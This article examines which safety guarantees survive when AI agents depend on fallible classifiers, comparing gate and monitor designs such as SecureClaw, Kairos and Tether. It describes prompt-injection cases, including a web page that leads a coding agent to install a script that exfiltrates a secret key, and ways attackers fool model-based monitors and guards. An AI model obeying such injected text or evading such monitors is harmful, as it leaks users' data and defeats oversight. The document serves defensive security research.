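# Which safety guarantees hold when a system depends on fallible AI classifiers, rankers and models

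## What is a deterministic guarantee, and which AI parts cannot give one?

A deterministic guarantee is a statement that a computer system will always, or will never, do a particular thing, with no probability attached. One example is "This program never emails a payroll file to an outside address." An engineer establishes this by examining the code and showing that no input leads to the forbidden result. Security software has long relied on such guarantees. They matter for AI because of agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses the next step and carries it out through tools such as a mailbox or a file store.

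Language models are hard to examine that way. Their behaviour comes from billions of learned weights, and nobody knows how to inspect those weights and show that a model will recognise every confidential document. "Confidential" also has no exact definition, so there is no precise claim to prove. Designers therefore put ordinary code around the model and use that code to make the final decision. But the code often needs facts that another model supplies, and then the guarantee depends on whether that model was right.

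### One request through an office assistant

A hypothetical assistant handles files and email for a company with one firm rule: confidential files never leave the company. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar case, in which an agent emails contracts to a vendor and might send data the vendor has no right to see. In our example, an employee asks the assistant to send a haulage firm whatever it needs to quote for a warehouse move. The assistant starts each request with an empty memory and goes through four steps.

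| Step | What a model does | What code does |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Reads each file and scores how likely it is to be confidential | Compares the score with a cut-off and stores the label |
| Ranking | Orders the files by usefulness for the task | Passes on the top five |
| Draft | Writes the email and proposes a recipient and attachments | Holds the proposal until the gate has checked it |
| Gate | Nothing | Looks up the recipient and the labels, then sends or refuses |

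The labelling step uses a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category. The classifier gives each file a score between 0 and 1, and code labels the file "confidential" if the score is above a fixed threshold, say 0.5, and "public" if it is below. A signed supplier contract scores 0.93 and is labelled "confidential"; a floor plan scores 0.04 and is labelled "public". A memo about closing the old warehouse, which the staff have not yet heard about, scores only 0.38, perhaps because it reads like a routine note on logistics. It is labelled "public", which is a miss, meaning that the classifier lets something protected through as harmless. An already published press release on last year's results scores 0.61 because it is full of financial figures, so the assistant will not send it out, which is a false refusal.

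Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch the memo and would also put more harmless files out of reach. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe the same trade-off, and add that a yes-or-no label throws away information: once the memo and the floor plan are both "public", the gate can no longer tell the doubtful case from the clear one. (How many false refusals a given threshold produces also depends on how rare confidential files are.)

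The gate is code outside the model that checks each proposed action against a policy. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe it formally. Let s be the current state, which for the assistant means the stored labels and the list of files the drafting model has opened. Given a proposed action t, a function Δ computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t), and a policy Π maps that state to Allow or Block. The gate suspends the action and computes s′. If Π(s′) is Block, the gate discards s′, keeps s, and returns a reason so that the model can try something else. If Π(s′) is Allow, the action runs and s′ becomes the current state. No model takes part in this cycle, but s includes labels that already reflect a model's judgement.

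A drafting model that has read the supplier contract can copy its terms into the body of the email, so the assistant's gate checks more than attachments. It treats an email as containing every file the model opened while writing it, and refuses to send it to an outside recipient if any of those files is labelled confidential. A stricter design keeps the raw text away from the model. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) illustrates this with an invoice. A trusted program stores the invoice and gives the model only a reference number and a short summary (vendor, amount, due date). The model proposes sending that reference to an approver, a policy engine approves that exact request, and a separate program checks the approval before it fetches the invoice and sends it. If the recipient changes after approval, the request no longer matches the approved one and the send fails.

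### Where the gate comes from

The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that one of them might write programs to steal data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

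The size requirement rules out AI models as part of the gate. Anderson judged that GCOS III, a mainframe operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to qualify. A language model, with its billions of weights, is much further from qualifying. Anderson's monitor also took its authorisations from an outside authority and did not check whether that authority had classified a document correctly. In the office assistant, a model takes the place of that authority.

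In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder credited E. Glaser with the principle of fail-safe defaults, which is that a system should deny access unless it finds a reason to permit it. They argued that a design mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to make it refuse access, which somebody soon complains about, while a mistake in a mechanism that looks for grounds to exclude tends to make it allow access, which nobody notices in normal use. For the assistant, "send only files labelled public" follows this principle and "refuse files labelled confidential" does not. The two rules give the same result for every labelled file, but the first holds back a file that has no label yet and the second sends it. Neither rule helps with the warehouse memo, because its label is wrong.

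Current advice applies the same idea to language models. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. Language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so a line buried in the haulage firm's email might get the assistant to attach something it should not. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this and recommends "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards that constrain the actions of the system". *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an architecture proposal without test results, also calls for deterministic enforcement before any consequential effect.

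Six cyber agencies from five countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, gave similar advice in May 2026. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, recommends constraints that agents cannot override and a central policy decision for each action. It also recommends machine-learning filters and a second agent to check new tasks against policy. Those are reasonable extra layers, but they are models, and a reader using the guidance as a checklist could easily assume they are as strong as a fixed rule.

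### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Removing a model's randomness does not enable it to give a deterministic guarantee of safety. Language models usually pick each next word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable word each time, though repeated runs in service can still differ. A classifier with no randomness at all would give the warehouse memo 0.38 on every run, and so would miss it every time. Repeatability helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it also helps an attacker, who can find one wording that gets past the classifier and use it again.

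Ma and Schmid ran their main experiments on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Without any defence, 31.48% of the 629 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded, as did 91.65% of the 2,000 attacks in Agent Security Bench. These rates are probably a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but they show that an agent can still often do what an attacker wants at that setting.

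A hard limit can also contain an unpredictable component. Ma and Schmid assume that the program running the language model is hostile. Their proof holds even if that program forges requests, alters recipients or replays old approvals, because only a separate sending program can reach the outside world. With the design in place, 4 of the 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and none of the 2,000 other attacks did. The limit held in all four, but the policy was too coarse and allowed the attacker's action, such as a permitted kind of request aimed at a person the attacker had chosen.

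### Four grades of assurance

Safety claims about such a system differ a good deal in strength, and it helps to sort them into four grades.

An unconditional guarantee holds whatever the AI parts output, provided the trusted code works as specified. In the assistant, one such guarantee is that no email goes to an outside address if the drafting model opened a file labelled confidential while writing it. This holds even if the ranking is useless or an attacker controls the drafting model. It also holds if the classifier labels every file public, but then it protects nothing. Such a guarantee is unconditional only with respect to the AI parts. Ma and Schmid prove that nobody can execute an unapproved request, but their proof relies on many premises, none of them about a model's accuracy. These include that approvals are infeasible to forge, that the check covers every field that could change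 the outcome, and that no route to the outside bypasses the checking program.

A conditional guarantee is a property proved on the assumption that some AI output is correct. The company's actual rule, that confidential files never leave, is a conditional guarantee because it follows from the gate's code if every confidential file is labelled correctly. Ma and Schmid prove a similar guarantee in their second theorem, that the model cannot reach protected text. An attacker who guesses reference numbers succeeds with probability at most qN/2^κ, where q is the number of guesses, N is the number of references in use, and κ is at least 128. With a million guesses and a million live references, that probability is at most about 3 in 10^27. But the theorem covers only fields that the deployment has marked as sensitive, and Ma and Schmid state that it excludes sensitive fields left unmarked by mistake.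 The proof puts no bound on how likely such mistakes are.

A statistical bound supplies such a number by inferring an upper limit on a failure rate from a sample. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend testing the classifier on N cases with known answers, counting the failures k, and taking the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the 1 − α point of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. If the assistant's classifier misses 3 of 1,000 known confidential files, the limit at 95% confidence (α = 0.05) is about 0.8%. This requires that the test files resemble the real ones, that the trials are independent, and that attackers cannot influence the errors. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume the last condition and leave others to check it. That assumption looks fragile for an office assistant, since outsiders write some of the files the assistant reads.

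The weakest grade is a record of test results with no bound. Suppose the company hires specialists to trick the assistant into leaking a file, and they fail after two weeks. They chose their attacks by ingenuity, not by sampling, so no failure rate can be calculated from the results. Anderson made this point in 1972 about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers: their failures "provide no basis for asserting that a system is secure". The results depended on who was on the team, and no team known to Anderson had yet failed. Such tests are still worth running. Ma and Schmid tried 25 ways of getting round their sending program, along with 4 legitimate requests, and the program decided all 29 correctly, which is good evidence against coding errors of the kinds they thought to try.

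### Three ways the AI parts fail

Wrong classification is the failure that affects the gate directly. The gate sends the warehouse memo because it was wrongly labelled "public", even though every line of code worked as specified. The cause may be an ordinary error or an attack. If the classifier is a language model, a sentence hidden in a file can influence the label just as it can influence the draft.

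Poor ranking does not break any rule. If the assistant ranks an outdated floor plan above the current one, the gate still lets it through because the file is public and the recipient is permitted, and the haulage firm bases its quote on the old layout. Sharma and Shah recommend applying the hard constraints first and ranking only the remaining options. This prevents a high rank from bringing back a forbidden option, but it does not improve the choice among the permitted ones.

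The third failure is degraded operation, in which the model performs worse in service than in testing or does not answer at all. A provider may switch to a smaller version under heavy load, or the software may cut off a long file before the relevant page. When no label arrives, the gate must either fail closed (deny the request) or fail open (allow it). The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want agents to stop and call in a person in uncertain cases, and a designer can also let the classifier answer "unknown". Both measures work only if the system detects the problem. A classifier that has seen half a file still returns a score in the usual format, but the 0.8% limit was measured on a classifier that had read the whole file.

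## Which safety properties survive a wrong classification?

A wrong label breaks only the guarantees whose proofs rely on it. In the office assistant, the warehouse memo leaves the company because the gate treats the label "public" as fact. The same wrong label does not let anyone change the recipient of an approved email or send it twice, because the code that prevents those things does not use the label. SecureClaw is a good case for telling the two kinds of property apart because Ma and Schmid built it with separate mechanisms for protecting data and controlling actions, and also measured what happens when the labels are wrong.

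### Reference IDs and exact approvals

SecureClaw relies on three trusted programs. The gateway handles everything the model reads, the policy engine decides on requests, and only the executor can call the services that send email, move money or share files.

The gateway decides which fields need protection and keeps the originals in a separate store. The model instead gets a reference ID, which is an unpredictable string, not an encrypted copy of the invoice. The store records who may use each ID, in which session, until when, and for which destinations. The model can copy the ID into its notes or a later request, but only the trusted programs can exchange it for the invoice. Fixed rules produce the short summary that comes with each ID. They keep at most eight items per list, cut text at 512 characters, and replace email addresses and account numbers with stand-in tokens.

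An outgoing action then takes five steps.

1. The model proposes an action and its inputs, for example sending invoice INV_42 to an approver.
2. The gateway adds facts that the model must not control, such as the user's identity and the session, and writes out the whole request in one fixed format.
3. The gateway computes a digest, h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ)), where ρ is the request, Canon(ρ) is its fixed-format text and k is a secret key. Any change to the text changes this short code, and nobody without the key can compute it.
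4. The policy engine checks the request against the rules and returns an authenticated decision that contains the digest.
5. The executor recomputes the digest from the request it has received. It checks that the approval matches, is recent and has not served before, and that the user has confirmed if the rules require it. Only then does it exchange the ID for the invoice and send it. If any check fails, nothing goes out.

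Approving the exact request is much safer than approving the use of a tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the two using a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In one example, Alice approves a reply, and her approval permits the next use of the "send" tool. An injected instruction triggers the tool first, which sends her private data to the attacker, and her own reply then fails. If Alice instead approves the exact content, the injected call succeeds only if it sends the reply she approved. A narrow leak remains, because if the private data happens to equal the reply, the message is sent one step early, and an attacker who can time messages learns that the two match.

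### Two theorems with different premises

Ma and Schmid's first theorem covers approvals. An attacker who controls the program running the model wins if the executor accepts a request that the policy engine never approved, a request that differs from the approved one, or the same approval twice. The theorem gives the bound

P(attacker wins) ≤ P(forging an approval) + P(two different requests share a digest).

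With standard cryptography, both terms are negligible. The remaining premises are engineering requirements. The check must be complete, nothing can bypass it, and the executor must remember used approvals even through a crash. None of these requirements involves labels, so the theorem still holds if a classifier marks every field in the company as public.

A wrong label can still lead the policy engine to approve a bad action. If it wrongly approves sending the warehouse memo, the executor will send exactly that memo to the approved recipient.

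The second theorem, on keeping protected text away from the model, does need correct labels, because it covers only marked fields. The gateway passes an unmarked field to the model as plain text, and the model can repeat it in an answer, a note or a message to another agent. Hard-to-guess IDs don't protect that field, because the gateway never made an ID for it.

This theorem also describes a stricter system than the one tested, because it assumes that the model gets no summaries. A third theorem accounts for summaries in terms of how well an attacker could use them to tell two secrets apart. Ma and Schmid compared 122 pairs of records that differed in one sensitive place, and 35 pairs produced different summaries. Swapping one well-formed email address or bank account number for another never changed the summary, but a change near the start of a message always did. The model therefore receives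 some protected text by design, even when the labels are perfect.

Tests on other models fit this division. Ma and Schmid repeated the Agent Security Bench attacks on four more models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.7-Plus, and again none succeeded. They also ran three of these models without the defence, and between 49.8% and 85.4% of the attacks succeeded. A smaller experiment tested each mechanism without the other. With the reference IDs off and the executor still checking every action, protected data reached messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacked scenarios. With the IDs on and the executor's checks off, it reached none. The sample is small, but it supports the claim that neither mechanism can replace the other.

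### What deliberately wrong labels did

Ma and Schmid then introduced labelling errors on purpose. They used AgentLeak, a benchmark of 996 scenarios in which agents handle private records, 496 of them with an attack. They counted a leak whenever the actual value of a protected field appeared in the final answer, in a message between agents or in shared memory. (Their main result on this benchmark, 16 leaks in the 496 attacked scenarios, uses the benchmark's own scoring and is not comparable.)

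| Protected fields missed at random | Attacked scenarios that leaked | Share of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 3.63% |
| 5% | 44 | 8.87% |
| 10% | 65 | 13.10% |
| 20% | 85 | 17.14% |

The opposite error, hiding harmless fields, did almost no harm. When the gateway hid up to 20% of the harmless fields and missed no protected ones, nothing leaked in any of the 996 scenarios, and the agents completed between 81.6% and 82.2% of their tasks. Marking a field whenever there is doubt therefore makes sense in this system. The result may not carry over to the office assistant, because SecureClaw replaces a wrongly marked field with an ID that the agent can still use, whereas the assistant refuses to send a wrongly marked press release.

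Missed fields did not reduce the completion rate either, which stayed at or above 81%. An operator who monitors only whether the agent completes its tasks would therefore not notice that the labels were failing.

Ma and Schmid also tested a cautious fallback that uses the schema, the written description of each record's fields, to choose which fields to protect. It had no access to the correct answers, yet it leaked nothing in 996 scenarios and completed 85.9% of tasks. The result is encouraging for structured records such as payroll entries, where a field name like "salary" indicates what the field contains. The fallback probably helps less with the warehouse memo, which is ordinary prose with no field to mark it as unannounced news.

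### From 99% of fields to 88% of tasks

A separate detector, which sees the privacy instruction and the names and types of the fields but not their values, found 44,448 protected fields and missed 351, a detection rate of 99.22%. But it found every protected field in only 879 of the 996 tasks, or 88%. If the company promises that nothing private escapes while the agent works on a customer's case, the per-task figure is the relevant one, because a single missed field can break that promise.

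A rough calculation from Ma and Schmid's counts, which they do not make themselves, shows that the detector's misses cluster. It missed 351 of 44,799 protected fields across 996 tasks, which average about 45 fields each. If it missed each field independently, about 70% of tasks (0.9922^45) would have no miss, but 88% had none. The misses fall in 117 tasks, whereas independent misses would have affected nearly 300. Part of the clustering may arise because some tasks have many more fields than others. Another plausible cause is that a detector that misjudges a field name does so in every record that uses it. Clustering helps here by leaving more tasks without a miss, but correlated errors can also hurt, for instance when two checks miss the same thing.

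By the same arithmetic, randomly missing 1% of fields, with 45 fields per task, would expose at least one field in about 36% of scenarios, yet only 3.63% of the attacked scenarios leaked. Apparently most attacks did not extract the exposed value. It would be unwise to treat this as a safety margin, because Ma and Schmid chose the missed fields at random and the benchmark's attacks were not aimed at them, while a real attacker who found an unmarked field would target it.

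The 99.22% may be optimistic because it comes from the development inventory, the scenarios Ma and Schmid used while building the system. The detector could do worse on records from another company.

### Some labels are much harder to get right

An average detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of data. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested software that replaces sensitive text with placeholders before a prompt goes to an outside model provider. The paper describes the privacy guarantee as "exactly the detector's recall", the share of sensitive items that the detector finds. The detector combined fixed text patterns with software that recognises names, and the test used 500 invented documents full of personal details.

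The detector caught every email address, phone number and US social security number. It missed 6.0% of postal addresses, 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisation names, which often look like ordinary words. It also missed 79.8% of employee numbers until the researchers added one pattern for their format, and then it missed none. A company can fix a gap like this in minutes once someone notices it.

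Sensitive meaning is harder to remove than sensitive words. Some of the test prompts identified a person only by circumstances, such as a finance chief whose wife works at a competitor. In a 20-prompt sample, a small language model acting as judge could still identify the person or organisation in 95% of cases after redaction, the same share as with no redaction. Rewriting the text with another model did not help. The sample and the judge are both weak evidence for an exact rate, but the result is unsurprising because no single word in such a prompt is sensitive. The warehouse memo is sensitive in the same way.

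Labels for tools have the same weakness as labels for data. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) compared labels from OpenAI's o1 model with human labels for 80 tools. Agreement was very high (Cohen's kappa of 0.9456, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the model rated a web-browsing tool as low sensitivity, while people rated it as moderate because it could open phishing pages. A gate that relied on the model's label would repeat that mistake on every request involving the tool, so the error matters more than its share of the 80 tools suggests.

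*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a gate cannot reliably get its labels from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol's annotations are minimal and optional, and its guidance is to treat tools as untrusted.

### A fixed policy with a fallible model behind it

A designer can accept that some judgements will be wrong and limit what those errors can affect. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) run the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so that every file change and network request crosses one monitored boundary, even if it comes from a script the agent wrote. They state three guarantees that hold whatever the agent does and whatever the monitor decides: every effect on the outside world passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and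 an effect the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside. These guarantees assume that the monitor and its host computer are sound, that there is no unmonitored channel, and that the model's supplier does not collude with the attacker.

Hempel and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects. The monitor first applies a fixed policy, which refuses any effect that a rule forbids. The policy releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and its data is allowed to go to that destination. It defers everything else to an "oracle", which was a second language model in the tests and could be a person.

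Suppose a web page tells a coding agent to install a script that runs automatically whenever the agent saves a version of the code. The policy can't determine whether this is safe, so Kairos applies the change to a private copy and lets the agent continue. When the script runs, it tries to send out the user's secret key. The policy blocks that request, and the oracle, which now has evidence of what the script does, discards the change.

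The oracle reads text that an attacker may have written, so an attacker can fool it. But it can't override the policy's refusals, so the damage is limited to effects the policy deferred to it. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. The policy alone released 83% of the effects in ordinary work. Refusing the rest instead of asking the oracle gave about the same protection but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 85.1% to 42.7%.

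An attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds succeeded more often, in 8.8% of cases on a related benchmark with a weaker agent model. The successful attacks were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle misclassified the attacker's text in that document as what the user wanted. The test policies contained no outright prohibitions, because the researchers did not want to build knowledge of the attacks into them. The tests therefore did not cover prohibitions, the limit that matters most when the oracle is wrong.

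Kairos also shows that the effect of a missing label depends on the default. The monitor treats any source that the operator has not declared trusted as untrusted, so failing to recognise a trusted value only causes a deferral. But it treats any data that the operator has not declared sensitive as public, so failing to recognise sensitive data lets it out. Engineers reviewing a gate should check the default separately for each kind of label.

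### Machine-checked proofs still start from labels

Formal proof can remove doubt about the policy's logic, but not about its inputs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of an agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does to files and the network, and translates the record into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". Labels follow the data through these actions. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless report to an outside site. After the agent copies a sensitive inventory over the report, Tether denies the same upload command because the report has inherited the inventory's label.

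Sistla and colleagues used Lean 4, another proof assistant, to prove that seven properties of their policy hold for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's working memory if the run starts without any there. This property covers only data labelled Secret, and the researchers set the starting labels for each task from its description. If they had failed to label the inventory Secret, all seven proofs would still have been valid, but the agent could have uploaded the file and every copy of it.

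Three of the seven properties do not depend on data labels. The agent cannot alter protected system files or send anything to a blocked host. If the task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent can contact only those, local hosts and the application's own services. These properties rely on lists of file paths and host names, which a person can write down and check exactly. The office assistant could likewise send outside email only to addresses that the employee has approved for the task. The warehouse memo would still leave the company, but only the haulage firm would receive it.

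The proofs also depend on Tether translating each command correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested this by having a Gemini model try to bypass the monitor, and fixed the gaps this exposed. One gap involved hard links, which give a single file two names. Attack success fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the system. The proofs could not have revealed these gaps because they start from the translated actions.

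In the final evaluation, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Auto Mode, the model-based monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the same attacks in its default setting and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. Tether's perfect score should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers had refined their policy on runs from the same benchmarks. In the two benchmarks, 28.2% and 22.1% of runs fall outside Tether's scope because they require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding classifiers for those cases, with guarantees that would again be conditional, holding "modulo the classifier's correctness".

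### An allowed action may still be the wrong one

Some attacks can succeed even when the labels are correct. SecureClaw's coarse policy allowed four AgentDojo attacks, one of which made a permitted change to the wrong object. Ma and Schmid think that policies tied to particular people and objects would address these cases. Stricter designs such as CaMeL stopped all the attacks in the same test but completed considerably fewer tasks.

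Dongol gives a case that a more specific policy would not easily catch. Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker's email tells the agent to send the calendar without asking for a meeting, and the agent obeys. Under Dongol's definition this is secure, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting, even though Alice did not authorise what the agent did. Dongol also notes that a monitor that denies everything trivially satisfies his definition, so a designer has to check separately that the agent can do its job.

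The table sorts the properties by whether they survive a wrong label. Every property depends on the trusted programs working as specified and not being compromised. For example, an attacker who controls SecureClaw's executor can skip every check on outgoing actions.

| Property | Survives a wrong label? | Main premise |
|---|---|---|
| The action carried out is exactly the approved one (Ma and Schmid) | Yes | Nobody can forge approvals, and each approval covers every field that affects the outcome |
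| One approval permits one action (Ma and Schmid) | Yes | The executor's record of used approvals survives crashes |
| Nothing gets out without passing the gate (Hempel and colleagues) | Yes | No unmonitored channel exists |
| A refused action has no outside effect (Hempel and colleagues) | Yes | The monitor holds every effect until it decides |
| Data goes only to listed hosts (Sistla and colleagues) | Yes | The host list is right, and the monitor detects all network activity |
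| The model never sees protected text (Ma and Schmid) | No | The gateway marks every protected field and adds no summaries |
| Secret data never reaches an outside host (Sistla and colleagues) | No | The starting labels are right, and the monitor tracks every copy |
| The gate releases only authorised actions (Hempel and colleagues) | No | The policy, its labels and the oracle's judgements are all right |
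| An allowed action is what the user wanted | No, and correct labels do not ensure it | The policy captures the user's intention, including the right person and object |

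## Does denying whenever the classifier is unsure restore the guarantee?

No, because a classifier can be wrong without being unsure. Denying every unsure case reduces the number of wrong labels that the gate treats as facts, which is often worthwhile. But a confidential file that the classifier confidently labels "public" still goes out, so the company's rule that confidential files never leave remains a conditional guarantee.

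### Two thresholds in place of one

Suppose the company replaces the office assistant's single threshold of 0.5 with two, at 0.2 and 0.8. Code then labels a file "public" below 0.2, "confidential" above 0.8 and "unknown" in between, and the gate blocks unknown files from being sent outside. Researchers call the "unknown" answer abstention. The warehouse memo scores 0.38, so the gate now blocks it. The press release scores 0.61 and is still blocked, but the assistant can now tell the employee that the file's status is uncertain, which is more accurate than calling it confidential.

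C. K. Chow worked out where such thresholds belong. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) dates the option to abstain to a paper Chow published in 1957, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory to Chow's 1970 analysis of errors and rejections. Let p be the probability that a file is confidential, given its contents. A wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs c. Labelling the file "public" then has an expected cost of p, labelling it "confidential" has an expected cost of 1 − p, and abstaining always costs c. The cheapest choice is:

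- "public" if p < c
- "unknown" if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c
- "confidential" if p > 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule in this form. Setting c = 0.2 produces the thresholds 0.2 and 0.8.

A leak usually does more harm than a needless refusal, and this moves the lower threshold down. If a leak does harm L and a refusal does harm r, the assistant should send a file only if pL < r, or p < r/L. A company that considers one leak as bad as 100 needless refusals should send only files with p below 0.01.

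The rule's weak point is that nobody knows p, and the classifier's score is only an estimate of it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, and cites later work in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far from the true values. If one in ten of the files scoring 0.01 is actually confidential, the company is taking ten times the risk it meant to accept.

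Abstention does remove all errors in a special case. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits the result to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. It requires a finite list of candidate rules, one of them exactly right, and training examples with no wrong labels. A program can then keep every candidate that fits the examples and answer only when all of them agree. The right rule is always among those kept, so the answers are never wrong, and the program abstains less as examples accumulate. Nobody can write such a list for "confidential", and two employees might well disagree about how to label the memo.

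### Confident mistakes

The company also has a spreadsheet of floor areas, with a column marking the sites due to close. It looks like routine facilities data, so the classifier gives it a score of 0.05. With two thresholds, code still labels it "public", as it did with one. Catching it would require setting the lower of the two thresholds below 0.05, which would probably hold back a large share of the harmless files too.

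How many confident errors remain depends on the classifier. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested a guard model, a classifier that screens an AI assistant's answers for harmful content. It was wrong in 17.2% of cases. When it declined to judge the half of cases where its confidence was lowest, it was wrong in 5.5% of the rest. That leaves 2.75 confident errors per 100 original cases, or about one in six of the original errors. The guard was fairly well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores roughly matched how often it was right.

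*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the 2.75% chance that a case gets a wrong answer from the 5.5% chance that an answer, once given, is wrong. Both figures describe the same errors. A system that abstains on nearly everything can have a tiny overall chance of giving a wrong answer even if most of its few answers are wrong, so a buyer needs both numbers.

Some models almost never give intermediate scores. Na also measured a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, that guard would abstain in at most 0.2% of cases, however many of its verdicts were wrong.

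Choosing the most accurate classifier does not solve this. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on seven test datasets and measured the average gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy. The gap ranged from 8.75 percentage points for the paper's own model to 25.77 for Granite Guardian 2B. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the 13 at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its gap was 13.84 points.

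Lek and colleagues blame shortcuts, surface features that a model has learned to associate with one answer. In one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt could reverse a guard's classification. Another guard, WildGuard, flagged a harmless prompt with 99.44% confidence because it contained words typical of prompt injection. That error was on the cautious side, but an attacker will look for wording that makes a guard classify a harmful prompt as safe with equal confidence.

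### A model that reads and code that decides

*Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (Besanson, 2026) is the most detailed study of this design. It concerns facts that exist only as text, such as a manager's approval in a change ticket, which records a proposed change to a company's software. When an agent tries to make the change, a gate decides whether to allow it. The gate takes most facts from databases and gets the text-only ones in four steps.

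1. A model reads the ticket and scores every possible value of a fact, for example "no approval recorded" or "approval recorded on 1 July".
2. Code compares each score with two thresholds for that value, which gives true, false or unknown. If exactly one value comes out true, code stores it. Otherwise the fact is unknown.
3. Code works out what follows from the stored value. An approval is valid if its date falls within the 30 days before the request, and has expired if it is older.
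4. A fixed policy allows or denies the action. Any unknown fact leads to denial.

The model outputs only what is written in the ticket, not whether an approval is valid. This division of work seems sensible because a person can check the model's output against the ticket, and the 30-day rule stays in code that engineers can test.

Besanson set the thresholds using 150 tickets with known answers. For each value, code computed the lowest threshold at which no more than 1% of the tickets without that value would count as containing it. Besanson used another 150 tickets to estimate how often the stored facts were wrong or unknown.

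### The union bound

For each fact i that a model reads, let eᵢ be the probability that the gate stores a wrong value and uᵢ the probability that the fact is unknown. Besanson bounds the probability of a wrongful permission as follows.

If every stored fact is right, the fixed policy gives the right verdict. A wrongful permission therefore requires at least one wrong fact. It also requires that no fact is unknown, since unknown facts lead to denial. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which mathematicians call the union bound. So:

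P(wrongful permission) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

P(any wrong verdict) ≤ (e₁ + u₁) + (e₂ + u₂) + … + (eₙ + uₙ)

If the gate stores a wrong approval in 1% of requests and a wrong data location in 2%, it wrongly allows at most 3% of requests. This limit holds even if the errors are not independent, because overlap between them only lowers the true figure. It assumes that the facts from databases are correct and that the policy uses every relevant fact.

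In the formulas, abstention moves doubtful readings from e to u, so some wrongful permissions become denials, but confident misreadings stay in e.

Trying to get a smaller limit by showing that particular errors are harmless can go wrong, as in an example from Besanson. Suppose the policy allows a change only if a manager has approved it and it has passed a security review, and in fact neither has happened.

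| What the model misreads | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Deny |
| Only the approval | Deny |
| Only the security review | Deny |
| Both | Allow |

If the model misreads both facts together in 5% of tickets, and never just one of them, the gate wrongly allows 5% of requests. In a simulation of 10,000 such requests, it wrongly allowed 503. An engineer who tests one fact at a time would find no dangerous error and wrongly conclude that the risk is zero. The union bound gives 10%, which overestimates the risk and is therefore safe.

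Such joint errors are quite likely in practice, since one misleading sentence ("all sign-offs complete") could cause both errors. Besanson's original study plan relied on a limit that fails in this example. An outside review by an AI model raised the problem, and Besanson replaced the limit before running the experiments.

No one can lower the union bound without knowing how the errors overlap. Suppose each of the two misreadings happens in 2.5% of requests, and either one is enough to cause a wrongful permission. If they never happen in the same request, the rate of wrongful permissions is 5%, exactly the sum.

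A system can guarantee zero wrongful permissions if it meets a stricter condition, which is that every request the policy should deny stays denied under every combination of misreadings. Besanson exhaustively checked five configurations, and none met this condition. In one, misreadings could lead the system to permit 4,029 of the 20,040 combinations of facts that call for denial. In each of the other four, they could do so for 216 of 8,568.

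If a policy's decision depends on a fact, then there are two cases that differ only in that fact, one allowed and the other denied. If the classifier mistakes the denied case for the allowed one, the system wrongly permits it.

### What 36,000 readings produced

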